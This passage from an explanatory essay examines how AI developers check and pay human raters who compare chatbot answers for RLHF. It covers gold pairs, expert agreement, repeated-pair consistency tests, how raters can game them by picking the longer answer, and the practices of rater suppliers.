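where the gap is the difference in quality between the answers, and θ is her commitment, from 0 to 1. For a gap of 2, she picks the better answer 88% of the time if fully committed, 73% if half committed and 50% if not committed at all. The developer estimates θ from the gold pairs and pays the bonus if the estimate passes the test.

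Adding gold pairs only slowly reduces the developer's loss from not being able to see the rater's commitment, because she can respond to the test. With more gold pairs, anyone clearly above the cut-off is almost certain to pass, so she can save effort by working only a little above it. The loss therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold pairs. This is much slower than the exponential fall in the chance of a wrong verdict if her commitment were fixed. If the formula held exactly, going from 25 gold pairs to 100 would divide the loss by about 2.4. The result describes what happens as n grows large, so it doesn't show how big the loss is to begin with.

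The researchers want gold pairs that have nearly certain answers and look like the rest, for reasons that also follow from the model. Careful raters may disagree about a close pair, so a rater's choice on it reveals little about her effort, and a rater who recognises the gold pairs can save her effort for them. The researchers find suitable pairs with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answer people prefer, by selecting the pairs with its most confident predictions. In most of six datasets, the most confident 10% of predictions matched the recorded preferences more than 90% of the time. The researchers suggest that experts could then check the selected pairs. But these pairs are also the easiest, so they can show that a rater is attentive but not that she judges close pairs well.

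Liu, Cai and colleagues tested the idea with 90 raters on Prolific. Each rater chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the nine were gold pairs, and raters who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. The gold pairs looked like any others to 45 of the raters, while the other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction on which answer to select to get the bonus.

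| Kind of gold pair | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, raters who passed | Raters who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking gold pairs separated good raters from poor ones slightly better, by 11 percentage points compared with 7. With so few raters and only seven other pairs each, that difference could easily be due to chance. Two gold pairs are also far fewer than the few tens to a hundred the researchers recommend, and someone who guessed would pass a quarter of the time.

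Every rater could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether a bonus improves the work. It does give a little evidence about gaming. Raters who saw the instruction could have followed it and guessed on the other pairs, but those who passed still chose the safer answer on 90% of them. But the researchers had picked pairs with fairly clear answers, so honest rating took little effort. Raters might behave differently after hours of close comparisons.

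### Asking the same rater twice

Many pairs have no clear answer, and those are often the ones a developer wants opinions on. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of checking raters' work on such pairs. All four researchers also worked on the gold-pair study. They describe a rater by η, the share of pairs she judges with care, and assume she chooses at random on the rest.

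In the first method, an expert judges some of the same pairs, and the developer counts how often the two agree. The chance that they agree on a pair is

(1 + c × η) / 2

where c is larger when the pairs are clearer and the expert's taste is closer to the rater's. Suppose that on every pair 70% of people would choose one answer and 30% the other, and that experts split the same way. Then c is only 0.16. A rater who judges every pair with care agrees with the expert 58% of the time, one who is careful on 80% of the pairs agrees 56% of the time, and one who always flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. The developer would need about 10,000 expert checks to tell the first two apart with a 5% chance of error either way.

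Real datasets also contain clearer pairs. For three of the four datasets they examined, the researchers calculated that even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 checks per rater. They point out that if a rater judges 1,000 pairs a week, a developer who could afford that many checks could hire the experts to do the rating instead.

The second method is self-consistency monitoring, in which the developer shows the rater some pairs twice and counts how often she gives the same answer. The chance of a match is

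(1 + (1 − δ) × η) / 2

where δ is the share of pairs on which even a careful rater's second answer is no better than a coin flip. If δ is 0.02, a careful rater repeats her answer 99% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs does so 89% of the time. The developer can tell them apart about as reliably as before with only 50 or so repeated pairs. It also doesn't matter whether the rater shares an expert's taste.

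This advantage depends on δ being small, which it may not be when the questions concern values. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite decades of survey research in which people gave answers without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot. Converse (1964) found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences are probably stable when one chatbot answer is clearly better, but doubt that they are for questions such as whether an answer is politically neutral.

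If careful raters changed their minds on a quarter of the repeated pairs, δ would be 0.5, and the developer would need more than 800 repeats per rater for the same reliability. Close pairs weaken expert checks and may also make careful raters inconsistent, so expert checks and repeats could both fail on the same pairs.

Liu, Wang and colleagues derive two contracts from the repeated pairs. In one, the rater earns a bonus if she repeats her answer on at least a set number of them. In the other, her pay rises steadily with the share of answers she repeats. With n repeated pairs, the developer's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus, as with gold pairs, but in proportion to 1/n under steadily rising pay. No contract can make the loss shrink faster than 1/n. Going from 25 repeated pairs to 100 would divide the loss by about four under rising pay and by about 2.4 under the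 bonus.

The difference arises because the rater dislikes risk. A bonus that she might narrowly miss is worth less to her than the same average amount paid in small steps, so the developer has to offer more. If she cared only about her average pay, steadily rising pay would get the developer the ideal result with any number of repeats.

### Passing the test without reading

A rater who always picks the longer answer never contradicts herself. The table compares five strategies on a batch of pairs. In each pair, 70% of people, including experts, would choose the same answer, and that answer is the longer one in three quarters of the pairs. In the gold pairs used for the last column, one answer is clearly better, and it is the longer one half the time.

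| What the rater does | Repeats her answer | Repeats it when the order is swapped | Agrees with an expert | Right on balanced gold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each pair with care | 99% | 99% | 58% | Nearly 100% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first answer | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Predicts the popular answer | 100% | 100% | 70% | Nearly 100% |

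A rater who chooses by length scores higher than a careful one, both on repeated pairs and on agreement with experts, and needs only a second or two per pair. The model in *How Humans Help LLMs* leaves out such raters because it assumes that anyone who isn't careful chooses at random. Liu, Wang and colleagues don't assume that raters intend to do poor work, and attribute it to tiredness and lack of expertise. In an appendix, they note that an expert check detects careless work more easily if it follows a fixed pattern. Repeated pairs don't expose this kind of careless work, because a rater who follows a fixed pattern gives the same answer each time.

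Paying for consistency could affect honest raters too. A rater who reconsiders a close pair may change her mind and lose money, while one who follows a simple rule will give the same answer both times. To protect her bonus, she might also write down her answers or try to remember them. Leaving several days between the two showings would make that harder.

Gold pairs can catch raters who always pick the longer answer, but only if the developer balances the pairs so that the longer answer is right about half the time. Suppose a rater has to get 16 of 20 gold pairs right. If she always picks the longer answer, she has a 96% chance of passing when that answer is right in 90% of the pairs, but less than a 1% chance when it is right in half. A reward model that favours long answers could easily produce an unbalanced set. The check in *Users as Annotators*, which tests whether people prefer the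 stronger of two models, has the same weakness if the stronger model usually writes more.

A developer could also check how often each rater picks the longer answer, though some people like detail. Asking raters to explain their choices may be fairer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes a large international collection of preferences, required raters to write explanations for 28% of their choices. Having to explain slows down raters who pick by length, but they can get a chatbot to write the explanations.

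There is little evidence on whether real raters use such shortcuts. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared their contracts by calculation, so their results don't show how people respond to pay for consistency. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), people on Amazon's marketplace chose between two answers to questions about long videos. They didn't favour either position, and 93% of their choices went to the answer that the researchers had designed to be better. But none of them earned a bonus for consistency, so they had less reason to use a shortcut.

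Consistency can also mislead a developer when nobody is cheating. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", while others take it to mean "supportive" or "easy to act on". She will pass any test that repeats questions, but she may be measuring something the developer didn't ask about. The developer can find this out only by comparing groups of raters or asking them what they think the word means.

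When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing feedback data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those verdicts might have flipped whichever raters they removed, because fewer were left. But the researchers also found that inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction, so the errors are unlikely to cancel out.

### Learning the expert's taste

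The last row of the table covers bonuses for agreeing with experts. A careful rater who reports her own preference agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who predicts the expert's choice agrees 70% of the time. If each match pays 10 cents, she earns on average 1.2 cents less per pair by reporting her own preference. Paying raters to agree with each other also rewards prediction over honest reporting, but experts are easier to learn from than other raters if the rater sees their answers afterwards.

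The labels would then lose information that the developer needs. Models learn from preference data how strongly people favour one answer, and a 70/30 split means a mild preference. If every rater correctly predicts the popular answer and picks it, the preference will look unanimous in the data, even though 30% of the raters preferred the other answer.

The incentive is worse for a rater whose taste is opposed to the expert's, because the c in the formula is then negative. When c is −0.16, she agrees with the expert 42% of the time if she is careful and 50% if she flips a coin, so honest effort lowers her pay. Liu, Wang and colleagues think a rater and an expert are unlikely to disagree on most pairs. Such disagreement seems more plausible on a narrow set of questions, such as religious or political ones.

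Sometimes the developer wants raters to learn the expert's taste. If it has written a policy on medical advice, it needs raters who apply that policy, and matching experts is a reasonable test. But if it wants to know what the public prefers, a bonus for matching experts spoils the data. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes two developers' approaches in 2022. OpenAI's researchers selected raters partly by agreement. Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't filter them by agreement, although they banned a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that a larger and more varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one.

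Some raters may care more about how the model turns out than about the bonus. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite work by Hao and Duan in which raters misstate their preferences to pull a model towards their own interests, while the developer tries to learn over many rounds which rater is the most accurate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes training methods that remove the gain from such misreporting, but says they involve a trade-off with the quality of the final model. Repeated pairs wouldn't expose these raters, because they can misreport consistently.

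### What feedback companies and projects do

Mercor, which supplies raters to AI developers, recommends in its guide for customers that they pay raters by the hour rather than per task, at least when a project is starting. It says many of the top laboratories it works with pay hourly. According to the guide, raters paid per task rush, do the minimum that avoids disciplinary action and choose the easiest tasks, and prices need renegotiating whenever the instructions change. Mercor concedes that hourly raters have less reason to be efficient, and suggests monitoring how long each one takes.

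This fits the planet experiment, in which raters paid by the minute worked more slowly and more accurately. But the guide contains no measurements, and Mercor makes more money when raters work longer or cost more, because it charges a fixed percentage on top of their pay. Mercor admits that this arrangement can lead a supplier to recommend overqualified people.

The guide also lists mixed schemes and their drawbacks. Adjusting pay for quality requires an objective quality rating, which Mercor expects raters to dispute. This objection is especially strong for comparisons, because a rater can fairly say she just preferred the other answer. A bonus per task on top of hourly pay can make people hurry.

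Capping the paid time per task discourages raters from taking on long tasks, because it turns hourly pay back into pay per task for the hardest pairs. If the cap is ten minutes and a careful comparison takes twenty, the rater earns half her usual hourly wage. She can avoid the loss by skimming or by choosing an answer based on its length.

Liu, Cai and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, write that quality control for such data currently relies on trust or cumbersome checks by experts. They quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, a platform for this kind of work, and complained that people tried to cheat, then protested when they were removed without pay. One anonymous post isn't enough to tell how common such cheating is.

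Published projects often use simple attention checks. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 9.4% of the training tasks were checks, and raters who failed two or more had to leave. The project removed over 350 raters for failing several quality or performance checks, though it mostly responded to poor work with more guidance. *PlaylistEval* paid raters an average of $8.23 an hour and made 10% of its questions trivial checks. It planned to discard all the ratings of anyone who failed a check, but its raters passed all 40.

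Attention checks like these discourage raters from ignoring the questions altogether. They give raters no reason to prefer one answer over the other, so they avoid the distortions caused by paying for agreement or consistency. But a rater can pass a trivial check and still choose by length on every real pair.
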